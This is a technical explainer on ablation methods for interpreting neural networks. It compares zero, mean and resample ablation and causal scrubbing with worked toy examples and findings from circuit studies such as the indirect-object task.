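Zeroing a head alters the stream, and every later head then computes its attention weights from the altered stream. A later head may end up attending to different tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used a variant of zero ablation that prevents this. They were studying induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The variant takes two runs on the same input:

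1. Run the unmodified network, save the attention pattern of every head (the weights it puts on each position), and discard the logits.
2. Run the network again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and make all heads use their saved patterns.

Olsson and colleagues distinguish a pattern-preserving ablation, which zeroes a head's output while keeping the attention patterns fixed, from a full ablation, which lets the patterns change. In a pattern-preserving ablation, later heads attend to the same positions as before, but the vectors they copy from those positions no longer include anything from the zeroed head.

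Frozen-pattern ablation suits networks that have attention layers but no MLP blocks. With the attention patterns fixed, each head is a linear function of its input. Apart from a rescaling by normalisation, the logits are then a sum of separate terms, and zeroing a head subtracts exactly the terms that contain it without making later components malfunction. Olsson and colleagues therefore regard the method as a principled measure of a head's contribution in these networks. In small ones, they found that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, where in-context learning means predicting tokens late in a text better than early ones.

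This argument fails for models with MLP blocks. Suppose a neuron becomes active when its total input exceeds 5. A head always contributes 4, and the rest of the stream contributes between 0 and 2, so the neuron is active whenever the rest contributes more than 1. If a researcher zeroes the head, the total never exceeds 2 and the neuron never becomes active. The head carries no information, but zeroing it disables a neuron that does. Olsson and colleagues describe this possible effect as a shift in the neuron's effective bias, and freezing the attention patterns doesn't prevent it. They treat their evidence from models with MLP blocks as only suggestive.

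Freezing the patterns also hides the effect of any head that works by changing other heads' attention. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John". In a pattern-preserving ablation of the S-Inhibition Heads, the Name Mover Heads would reuse their saved patterns and still attend mostly to "Mary", so the S-Inhibition Heads would look much less important than they are. This may matter little in other settings. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) tried both versions, found similar results, and reported the pattern-preserving results.

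The choice of measure can also mislead, because a score can improve while the model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Zeroing most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. Their explanation is that some tokens are predictable from either general knowledge or earlier text, so damaging the model's use of general knowledge leaves more to be predicted from earlier text.

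### Where zero is a reasonable value

Some components have a natural off state at zero. Many networks contain neurons that output 0 whenever their input is negative. Another example is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of many learned features, most of which are exactly 0 on any given input. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.05, so zeroing it removes almost no constant offset, and on one of the rare inputs it puts the feature in the state it has on the other 99%. GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function that approaches zero when the input is strongly negative, so zero is close to an off state for them but not exactly one.

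The same reasoning can apply to a network's weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages models by overwriting weights instead of activations. Its main experiments set the weights to zero, which it calls "the most transparent fixed replacement rule". Replacing weights with the mean of their whole matrix gave nearly the same results, because that mean was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. Row and column means behaved less predictably.

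Training can also accustom a network to zeroed activations. Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero at each training step, so the network learns to work without them. Some developers also skip whole layers at random, which in a residual network is the same as setting those layers' outputs to zero. *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) removed random units from an image classifier. Accuracy fell almost in proportion to the number of units removed from the convolutional layers, but it fell less when units were removed from the dense layers, which were trained with dropout. The two kinds of layer differ in other ways, so dropout may not explain the whole gap. Dropout on single activations also doesn't prepare a network for losing an entire attention head at once.

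Zero ablation also suits questions about a component's whole contribution. The logit lens, for example, reads a prediction from the middle of a network by applying the final normalisation and output matrix directly to the residual stream after some layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, notes that this amounts to zeroing the outputs of all later attention layers and MLP blocks. Zeros suit this purpose because the researcher wants to know what the network has computed so far, and inserting the later layers' averages would add something it has not yet computed. The reading can still be off if the earlier layers have learned to offset a constant that the later layers always add.

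In the toy network, zeroing A correctly measures A's total contribution to the answer, which is (4 + s)/2. The result misleads only if a researcher treats the size of that effect as a measure of how much information A carries about s.

### Zero ablation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use zero ablation widely and defend it in different ways. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, calls it "a clear test of necessity" because it completely removes a head's contribution. The review credits Michel and colleagues with introducing the method for attention heads in 2019. They zeroed each of the 144 heads in Google's language model BERT and found that most contributed little to performance.

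Zero ablation best supports findings like theirs. If removing both a head's constant and its variation barely changes performance, then probably neither was essential, unless another head compensated. A large drop is harder to interpret, because performance may depend only on the constant.

*Thinking Sparks!* presents zero ablation as a test of how sensitive a model is to the removal of a head, without claiming that zero is the uniquely correct value. Its reason for not using mean ablation is that the feasible versions often discriminated only weakly between groups of heads. This is a weak reason by itself, because a sharp difference is useful only if it reflects the property the researcher wants to measure. In the toy network, zero ablation discriminates very sharply between A and B, although they carry the same signal.

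Controls offer a better defence of zero ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Zeroing them reduced performance on GSM8K by 40.6%, and mean ablation did similar damage. Zeroing five random heads reduced it by about 6%, with a standard deviation nearly as large, and changed performance on seven other tasks by less than 3%. So zeroing a few heads does little harm by itself in this model, and the large drop is evidence about those five heads in particular.

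*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds a control into its measure of a circuit's importance. It zeroes the circuit, then separately zeroes a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy with the random set zeroed − accuracy with the circuit zeroed) ÷ accuracy of the full model

If the full model's accuracy is 90%, and it falls to 72% with the random set zeroed and to 27% with the circuit zeroed, necessity is (72 − 27) ÷ 90, or 0.5. The subtraction removes the damage that zeroing does to a typical set of components. If the circuit's components have larger constants than the random ones, zeroing them does extra damage that the subtraction does not remove.

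Such constants could also make circuits look less specialised than they are, since removing a constant that every task needs would damage every task. The paper found that zeroing one task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks harmed other tasks about as much as zeroing their own circuits did. However, the conclusion held under mean ablation, so lost constants are unlikely to be the main explanation.

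Other studies use zero ablation without such a check. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed each of the 16 heads in a small transformer before, during and after a transition in what the model had learned. Before the transition, zeroing a head never raised the loss by as much as 0.02 nats (a nat is a unit of prediction loss). Afterwards, zeroing any first-layer head raised it by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. The paper attributes this to the first layer's role in reading the input tokens. It also warns that zeroing gives later layers inputs outside their usual range, and it leaves mean ablation to future work. The first-layer heads in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning* acted mostly as a constant, so the increase of more than 3 nats could come from a missing constant or from missing information about the tokens. Zero ablation alone can't separate these two explanations.

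## Mean ablation

Mean ablation replaces a component's output, μ + δ(x), with the constant part alone:

ã = μ = average of a(x′) over the inputs x′ in the reference distribution

In the toy network, component A outputs 4 + s, so its average is 4. Setting A to 4 makes the answer s/2, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. B's average is 0, so mean ablating B gives the same error as zero ablating it, 0.25. Mean ablation therefore ranks the two components equally, whereas zero ablation ranked A far above B.

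No other constant would do less damage to this network. If a researcher sets A to any value a, the average squared error is

(1 + (a − 4)²) ÷ 4

which is smallest at a = 4. Li and Janson describe when this holds in general. The researcher has to measure damage by squared error, and the later layers have to respond linearly to the component, with weights that are independent of its activation. Most networks are far from linear, and Li and Janson warn that the average could then be an "arbitrarily poor" replacement.

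### Choosing what to average over

Because the average keeps only what is constant across the reference distribution, the choice of inputs determines what counts as information.

In the earlier example, a Name Mover Head raises the logit of every name by 3 and that of "Mary" by a further 2. With the head intact, "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" has 11. If a researcher replaces the head's output with its mean over ABC prompts that draw on a hundred names, the boost of 3 remains because it is present on every prompt. The boost of 2 goes to a different name each time, so it averages about 0.02 per name. The logit of "Mary" falls to about 13, and that of "John" stays at about 11.

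Suppose the researcher instead averages over general text, where a name comes next only 1% of the time. The boost of 3 shrinks to 0.03, which leaves "Mary" at about 10 and "John" at about 8. The logit difference is 2 with either average. But if some other word has a logit of 12, the model would answer "Mary" with the ABC average and the other word with the general-text average. The ABC average tests whether the head helps choose between names, while the general-text average also tests whether it helps the model produce a name at all.

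For the Mary-and-John task, the main options compare as follows:

| Reference distribution | What the average keeps | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| General text | What the head adds in any text | The grammar, the names, the repetition, and the fact that a name comes next |
| ABBA and BABA prompts from one template | The grammar, and the fact that one name occurs twice | Which names they are, and whether the repeated name came first or second |
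| BABA prompts from one template | The grammar, the repetition, and the position of the repeated name | Which names they are |
| ABC prompts from one template | The grammar, and the fact that a name comes next | The names and the repetition |

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how much the choice could matter. They found that the S-Inhibition Heads carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from other prompts in which they had altered one signal or both, and the results roughly fitted a formula:

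logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when the names are random. With random names in the original positions, the measured logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45.

The repeated name comes first in every BABA prompt, so an average over BABA prompts alone would keep the position signal, which is the larger of the two signals. Replacing the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with this average would probably reduce the logit difference by only about a third, so the heads would look much less important than they are. An average over equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts would cancel the position signal.

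A researcher can also use a much narrower reference distribution. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes two prompts from one template by swapping two names, then moves the outputs of two Name Mover Heads by different amounts from their values on one prompt towards their values on the other. Moving them halfway gives the average of their outputs on the two prompts. This cancels the heads' preference for one name over the other and keeps everything the prompts share, including which two names are the candidates.

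The choice of reference distribution sometimes makes little difference, though. Li and Janson compared ablation methods on 156 heads and MLP blocks, measuring damage as how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The average damage from mean ablation was 0.0405 when the means came from the task's own prompts and 0.0412 when they came from prompts with three unrelated names. Both versions also ranked the components in nearly the same way. An average over 156 components could still hide a large difference for the few heads that signal the repetition.

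### Averages by position and by template

An attention head produces an output at every token, so a researcher also has to decide which tokens to average together. In Wang and colleagues' templates, the third token can be a name, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store" (the comma counts as a token), or "and", as in "After Mary and John went to the store". Averaging over the third position in both templates would blend the head's output at a name with its output at a conjunction.

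Wang and colleagues' separate averages for each position in each template avoid this. For each template, the procedure was:

1. Fill the template with three random names, a place and an object, and repeat this to get several ABC prompts.
2. Run the network on each prompt and save every head's output at every position.
3. Average the outputs for each head and position.
4. Run the network on a real prompt from the same template, and replace the output of each head outside the circuit with the matching average.

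According to Miller and colleagues, each average used only about seven prompts. With so few prompts, the average still contains some information about the particular names in them. In the example above, seven names would share the boost of 2, with about 0.29 for each. If "John" were one of them, the ablated logit difference would be 1.71 instead of 2. A larger sample reduces this effect, and Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness score depends on the sample size.

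Prompts of different lengths create another problem, which Li and Janson met when they averaged activations at each position over 20,000 prompts. Few prompts reach the last positions. At the final position of the longest prompt, the average is that prompt's own activation, so mean ablation changes nothing. Li and Janson solved this by pooling all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards into a single average.

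Averages by position are hardest to justify for open-ended text. *Thinking Sparks!* studied models that write out solutions to maths problems. These solutions vary in length and content, so the 200th token might be in the middle of an equation in one and in a restatement of the question in another. A pilot experiment compared two sets of five heads, one that the paper's circuit analysis linked to reasoning and one from the base model. Mean ablation of either set lowered performance on competition problems from about 60 to about 50. The two sets may matter equally, or averaging over unrelated moments in different solutions might do similar damage whichever heads are replaced. The pilot can't distinguish these explanations.

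### When the average is not a natural value

The toy network has been linear so far. Suppose a later unit adds this term to the answer:

3 × max(0, 1 − |A − 4|)

On natural inputs A is either 3 or 5, so |A − 4| is 1 and the unit adds 0. An MLP block could compute the term with three neurons that output 0 below a threshold. Training would not discourage this, because the term never affects the answer on natural inputs.

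Setting A to its average of 4 switches the unit on, and it adds 3 to every answer.

| s | Answer with A set to 4 | Squared error | Answer with A set to 0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3.5 | 6.25 | −1.5 | 6.25 |
| −1 | 2.5 | 12.25 | −2.5 | 2.25 |
| Average | | 9.25 | | 4.25 |

The lost signal still accounts for only 0.25 of the mean-ablation error, and the unit accounts for the other 9. A now looks 37 times as important as B, a worse distortion than under zero ablation, even though 4 is closer than 0 to the natural values, 3 and 5. The mean minimises the average squared distance to the natural values, but it need not be one of them.

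This can happen in a real network when a component's activations fall into clusters. To test whether heads copy names, Wang and colleagues fed names into them and checked whether each name was among the five tokens the head's output most favoured. All three Name Mover Heads passed more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so their outputs probably form a separate cluster for each name. The average over ABC prompts would then lie between the clusters and weakly favour many names at once, which the head may never do on a real prompt. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which divides a model's activations into regions, avoids representing each region by a running mean, partly for this reason.

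A mean that falls between clusters does the most harm when a later component depends on it nonlinearly. Name Mover Heads have a strong direct effect on the logits that is nearly linear apart from the final normalisation, so the mean is probably a reasonable replacement for their outputs. S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where other heads attend. The softmax that computes attention weights is nonlinear, so the mean of the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs could have effects that no natural output has.

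Curved representations raise the same problem. Suppose a head represents the day of the week as one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 10. The average of the seven points is the centre, which is 10 units from every day. The centre has no angle, so tiny contributions from other heads would determine the response of a later component that reads the day from the angle.

If the activations fill a disc of radius r, mean ablation is safer than resample ablation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that resampling one coordinate can push a point outside the disc. For example, if two natural activations are (r, 0) and (0, r), taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other can give (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre. Replacing a coordinate with its average can't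 do this, because it only moves the point closer to the centre.

But this advantage depends on the shape of the region. Suppose two neurons always have nearly equal activations, anywhere between 0 and 10. Setting the first to its average of 5 while the second is at 10 produces a pair that never occurs naturally, although each value is common by itself. Grant and colleagues call such departures from natural activations pernicious when they switch on hidden pathways, as setting A to 4 does in the toy network. They are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers.

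An average can also be much shorter than the vectors that go into it. If a head writes one of 100 vectors, each of length 10 and all at right angles to one another, their average has a length of only 1. This affects the other components because normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose the head's vector has length 6 and the rest of the stream has length 8, at right angles to it, so the total length is 10. If mean ablation replaces the head's vector with an average of length 0.6, the total falls to about 8, and normalisation scales up everything else in the stream by about 25%. The other components' contributions to the right answer grow, which hides part of the damage from losing the head. A single head usually makes up much less of the stream than this, but ablating a circuit's complement replaces most of the heads at once.

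### How well the defences hold up

Mean ablation removes only the part of a component's output to the residual stream that responds to the input, and the method is often defended on this ground. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) gives this defence. It studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and replaced the outputs of suspect heads with their averages over all the evaluation images. However, later layers may still respond to the average in a way they never respond to a natural output.

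As a partial control for this problem, the study mean-ablates the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, ten times with different random choices. If ablating the random heads has little effect and ablating the suspect heads shifts predictions in the expected direction, general disruption is an unlikely explanation. The control would still miss a disruption specific to the suspect heads, for instance if their outputs were more sharply clustered than the random heads' outputs.

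Miller and colleagues also argue that mean ablation keeps the model closer to its usual distribution of activations than zero or noise ablation does. This is true on average, as the squared-distance argument shows, but not for every input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that the mean still shifts the model's activations when the input is unusual. On such inputs δ(x) is large, so the component's normal output is far from μ.

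Li and Janson's results on the indirect object task give a rough idea of how much mean ablation improves on zero ablation. Zeroing a component did 0.0584 of damage on average, compared with 0.0405 for mean ablation. They also searched for the constant that did the least damage to each component. For the median component, this constant did only a third as much damage as the mean, so about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation was a side effect of the inserted value. For zero ablation, the share was nearly nine-tenths.

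The choice of replacement value sometimes hardly matters. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) replaced the attention patterns in small transformers with either uniform attention over the tokens or each head's average pattern over the test set. Both replacements gave the same result across 180 models with two or three layers. One possible reason is that an average of attention patterns is still a valid attention pattern, since its weights are never negative and still add up to 1, whereas an average of a head's output vectors may not be a valid output.

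## Resample ablation

An average can fall on a value that the component never outputs. Resample ablation avoids this by taking the replacement from an actual run of the network on another input, x′:

ã = a(x′)

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose x′. In independent resampling, the researcher draws it at random from the reference distribution. In paired resampling, the researcher writes it by altering the prompt under study.
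2. Run the unmodified network on x′ and save the component's activation at each token position.
3. Run the network on the original prompt x, overwrite the component's activation at each position with the saved one from the same position, and let the later layers compute from the result.
4. Compare the output with what the unmodified network produces on x, and repeat over many prompts.

The main advantage of resample ablation is that the component produces every inserted activation on some input. Its main weakness is that the rest of the network is still processing x, so the inserted activation and the others may never occur together in an unmodified run.

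### Natural values in unnatural combinations

In the toy network, A outputs 4 + s, B outputs s, and the answer is ((A − 4) + B) ÷ 2. To resample A independently, the researcher draws a second signal s′, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of s, and sets A to 4 + s′.

| s | s′ | A set to | B | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 3 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
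| −1 | +1 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | | | | | 0.5 |

A is often 3 and B is often +1, but never on the same input. Under resample ablation, A and B disagree half the time and the answer is 0, which the network never gives without ablation.

The average error of 0.5 is exactly twice the 0.25 from mean ablation. Mean ablation removes A's signal, which leaves an error of −s/2. Resampling removes the same signal and also inserts s′, so the error is (s′ − s)/2, and its square is

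(s′² − 2ss′ + s²) ÷ 4

Both s² and s′² are always 1, and ss′ averages 0 because it is +1 as often as −1. The average is therefore 2/4 = 0.5, with 0.25 from the deleted signal and 0.25 from the inserted one. The inserted signal doubles the error in this way whenever the later layers respond linearly to the component and the researcher measures damage by squared error, because δ(x′) varies as much as δ(x) and is independent of it. Resampling B also gives 0.5, so resample ablation ranks A and B equally, as mean ablation does.

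Li and Janson found something close to this doubling in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the least harmful constant did a third as much damage as the mean and 17.7% as much as an independently resampled activation. These ratios suggest that resampling a typical component does a little under twice the damage of mean-ablating it. That fits the linear case, since their measure of damage behaves much like squared error when the change is small. The gap was wider for whole circuits. With the best 1,000-edge circuit they found under each method, ablating all other edges by independent resampling did about three times the damage of mean ablation.

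The doubling also depends on how the researcher scores the output. Averaging the toy network's answers over many draws of s′ before comparing them with s gives s/2, the same as mean ablation, because the inserted signals cancel. In the online discussion *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*, one participant defended mean ablation, arguing that a resampled activation "biases the model toward some particular corrupt output". Another replied that mean ablation and a single resampled run are both ways to approximate, with less computation, the network's output averaged over all possible replacements. If a component affects the logits linearly, the average logit difference is the same under mean and resample ablation, so the extra damage from resampling will show up in a score based on the error for each prompt but not in a faithfulness score based on that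 average.

Most networks aren't linear, and then either method can be the safer one. Mean ablation did badly when the toy network had an extra unit that became active near A = 4. Resampled values of A are always 3 or 5, so that unit stays off and the error remains 0.5, compared with 9.25 for the mean. Now suppose the extra unit reads both components and adds this term to the answer instead:

3 × max(0, 1 − |A − 4 + B|)

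On natural inputs, A − 4 + B is 2 or −2, and the unit adds nothing. When resampling makes A and B disagree, the sum is 0 and the unit adds 3. The answer is then 3 instead of +1 or −1, for a squared error of 4 or 16. These errors average 10 and occur on half the runs, so the overall error is 5. Mean ablation sets A to 4, so the sum is 1 or −1, the unit stays off and the error stays at 0.25. Resampling therefore prevents errors from later components that react to unusual values of A, but not from those that react to unusual combinations of A and B.

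### What a pair of prompts can test

Independent resampling deletes everything the component carried about the current prompt and keeps only the component's usual range and pattern of activations. Paired resampling deletes whatever differs between the two prompts and keeps what they share. It causes less conflict, because most of what the inserted activation carries is still true of the original prompt. Li and Janson consider this the main reason paired resampling is popular. In their search for circuits of 1,000 edges, independent resampling did more than five times the damage of paired resampling.

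Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes paired resampling as a way to choose which piece of information to change while controlling for the others. Their example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while using activations from the Italian version of the prompt locates the parts that represent the language. To find what determines which fact the model recalls, they would compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

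The choice of altered prompt also affects the size of the result. In the earlier example, the logits were 15 for "Mary" and 11 for "John", including a Name Mover Head's extra boost of 2 for "Mary". If the researcher inserts the head's output from a prompt whose answer is "Nora", that boost goes to "Nora" and the logit difference falls from 4 to 2. If the altered prompt's answer is "John", "Mary" falls to 13 and "John" rises to 13, so the difference falls to 0. The same head on the same original prompt therefore looks twice as important in the second experiment.

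Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter an indirect-object prompt. Applied to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they look like this:

| Names in the altered prompt | Answer | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora and Gary … Gary | Nora | The names | The repetition and the position of the repeated name |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which of the two names is the answer | The two candidates and the position of the repeated name |
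| Mary and John … Mary | John | The answer and the position of the repeated name | The two candidates and their order |
| Mary and John … Naomi | none | The repetition | The two candidates and their order |
| Gary and Nora … Naomi | none | The names and the repetition | The grammar |

The next word in all of these prompts should be a name. Resampling between them therefore can't locate the components that represent "a name is needed here", because those components behave the same way on the original prompt and its replacement.

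The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the S-Inhibition Heads shows how much the choice of source prompt can matter. With both of the heads' signals intact, the logit difference was about 3.5. With outputs from the Nora-and-Gary prompt, the position signal survives and the formula predicts about 2.3. With outputs from "John and Mary … Mary", the name signal reverses and the prediction is 1.3. With outputs from "Mary and John … Mary", both signals reverse and the prediction is −3.3, so the model would strongly prefer "John". A researcher who resampled only from prompts with new names might conclude that these heads play a minor part in the circuit.

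Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar dependence. They made the swap in the opposite direction, putting activations from the original prompt into a run on an altered one, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they altered only the second mention of the repeated name, they detected one of the three Name Mover Heads by logit difference. When they altered the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the method detected all three. They recommend trying several alterations.

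Comparing different altered prompts can also show which component depends on which word. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there recognises the pair. If the altered prompt keeps "Peace" but replaces "Nobel" with a random word, inserting the head's output from that prompt breaks the completion. Inserting the embedding of "Peace" has no effect, because it is the same in both prompts. If the altered prompt keeps "Nobel" and replaces "Peace", the results are reversed. If both words are replaced with random ones, either insertion breaks the completion, so the researcher learns that both parts matter but not which word each depends on.

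For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise using small alterations while looking for the relevant components. To test a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of altered prompts that together vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. But Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of an inserted activation depends more on the state of the rest of the network when the two prompts differ a lot. Paired resampling also ties the replacement to the original prompt, so it fails Woodward's independence condition across a set of prompts.

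### Behaviours with no obvious altered prompt

In some tasks, the input is easy to alter. Li and Janson describe one in which a model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Researchers change the first year to one ending in 01, so nearly every two-digit ending is equally valid. The altered sentence is still ordinary English and lacks only the information the model needs to rule out the earlier years.

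It's much harder to find a suitable alteration to the text for a general ability, such as writing grammatical English or following an argument. No single word carries the relevant information, and removing everything the ability depends on would leave a very different text. Li and Janson add that even when a suitable alteration exists, someone has to invent it for each task, and people may reasonably choose different ones.

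The two prompts also need the same number of tokens if the researcher matches activations by position. Missing and added words caused this problem in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how language models recover from corrupted inputs. Its patching experiments cover only replaced words and misspellings, and exclude any example in which the corruption changed the number of tokens. The results therefore don't show which activations matter when a model recovers from a missing word.

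Adding random noise to the input removes the need for a second prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of the words that name a subject, such as a landmark. Noise three times as large as the embeddings' usual standard deviation cut the average probability of the correct answer in GPT-2 XL from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then restored original activations to see which ones brought the answer back. Researchers still use this approach, for example in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). However, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise the model can recover the answer by itself.

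Noise can also disrupt more than the information it is meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda found that Name Mover Heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacing one name with another kept this pattern but exchanged the two names' roles. Under noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' original outputs recovered the full logit difference after a name replacement but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that did not occur in training, and they recommend using noise only when no suitable replacement words exist.

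### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is the most developed method based on resampling. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced it in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It tests an entire explanation of a behaviour instead of a single component.

The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of which parts of the network compute what, and from which inputs. Redwood Research's example is a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks the second, and component D reports whether either check succeeded. Component C and the third number are supposed to be irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher who runs the network on (5, 6, 7) can make two kinds of swap without harming performance:

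- A component with a stated role can take its activation from any input on which that role gives the same result. A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3.
- A component that is supposed to be irrelevant, such as C, can take its activation from any input at all.

The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each component, it picks a random input from those the hypothesis allows, then repeats the process for whatever feeds into that component. A single run can therefore combine activations from many inputs. Redwood Research scores the result on a scale where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled.

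Wang and colleagues' experiment on the S-Inhibition Heads works like one step of this algorithm. If the hypothesis is that these heads carry only the position of the repeated name, the researcher can replace their outputs with those from any prompt that has the repeated name in the same position, whatever the names are. This preserved 69% of the logit difference, so the hypothesis is mostly right but leaves out the name signal.

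Redwood Research chose resampling because it directly tests what people usually mean when they call a component irrelevant. They mean that the activation's connection to the current input doesn't matter. Later layers may still need the activation to be in its usual range, so inserting enormous values could change the output. Independent resampling keeps the component's usual distribution of activations and breaks only the link with the input. Zero and mean ablation also remove the variation, so in Redwood Research's view they test a slightly different network.

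This is a good argument for using resampling to test whether a component is irrelevant. If it is irrelevant, conflict between its inserted activation and the rest of the network shouldn't affect the behaviour. The argument is weaker for measuring how important the component is. In the toy network, an error of 0.5 correctly shows that A's signal matters, but half of that error comes from the inserted signal.

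Redwood Research's algorithm uses one random input for all the irrelevant components that feed into a given component, which keeps their activations consistent with one another. If each took its activations from a different input, the result would depend on whether the researcher treated an attention layer as one component or as twelve heads.

Redwood Research tested its explanation of how a small transformer decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The explanation named three heads that check the number of parentheses and how they are nested. It scored 88% with added detail about how two of the heads count, 84% with added detail about the third head's nesting check, and 72% with both. The version with both combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. Scores tend to fall as an explanation becomes more specific, because it then permits more swaps.

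A second test examined induction heads in a two-layer model. Under the standard account, in which the heads match the current token with an earlier copy, the test recovered only 35% of the performance. The score rose to 86% after several changes to the account, such as letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one. Mean ablating the heads would have shown that they matter, but couldn't have shown how much the standard account leaves out.

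### Objections to causal scrubbing

A high score does not guarantee that the explanation is right. Redwood Research acknowledges that if two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a component detects. Errors can also cancel. Suppose two components each add the same mistake, +1 or −1, to a network's answer, so the squared error is always 4. If a researcher wrongly declares both components irrelevant and takes their activations from two different inputs, the mistakes cancel half the time. The average squared error falls to 2, so the scrubbed network does better than the original and the explanation scores above 100%, even though it leaves out the cause of the errors.

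*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* objects that the method can't distinguish explanations that give the same outputs for the same inputs. A commenter points out that this depends on how detailed the researcher's explanation is. An explanation that lists the separate steps of one sorting algorithm will fail on a network that uses another, but one that treats the whole sort as a single step will pass. The commenter recommends thinking of causal scrubbing as a way to compute a prediction that follows from the hypothesis.

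Some objections concern how strict the test is. The algorithm swaps activations only between inputs that match exactly on the stated feature, so it can't test an explanation involving a continuous quantity by swapping between inputs with nearly equal values. One commenter on the original post worried that the method sets the bar for a circuit too high, though researchers accept explanations that score well below 100%. The running time also grows exponentially with the size of the explanation in the worst case.

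A few months after publication, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote of scores such as 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but he saw no way to decide whether a partly correct explanation was good enough to be useful. He suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail.

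In a later comment, Shlegeris still called the score the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation covers. He said the poor results had led his group to abandon interpretability research, and he doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model. Explanations of toy models have done better. Another commenter, who implemented the method separately, found that the published explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic held up quite well.

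## When off-distribution activations mislead

Zero, mean and resample ablation can all put a network into an off-distribution state, meaning one that it never reaches on natural inputs. Such a state may contain an activation outside its usual range, such as a 0 from a neuron that normally stays between 8 and 12, or it may combine ordinary activations that never occur together. Researchers can fairly easily measure how far an edited state is from natural ones, but recent results suggest that this distance alone is a poor guide to whether an experiment is misleading.

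### Measuring how natural a state is

The usual measures compare an edited activation with natural ones collected by running the unmodified network on many inputs.

- Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the edited activation to the closest natural activation in the sample.
- Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the sample's average, in units of how much natural activations usually vary in that direction.
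- Local principal components are the few directions in which nearby natural activations vary most, and the measure is the part of the edited activation's offset that lies outside those directions.
- Earth mover's distance compares whole collections, and is the smallest average distance one would have to move the edited activations to make them match the natural ones.

In the earlier example, two neurons have nearly equal activations between 0 and 10, and mean ablation of the first can produce the state (5, 10). Suppose natural states have a standard deviation of 4.1 along the line where the two activations are equal and 0.2 perpendicular to it.

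| Measure | Edited state (5, 10) | Natural state (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance from the average, (5, 5) | 5 | 7.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | about 3.5 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 18 | about 1.7 |
| Distance outside the local principal components | about 3.5 | about 0 |

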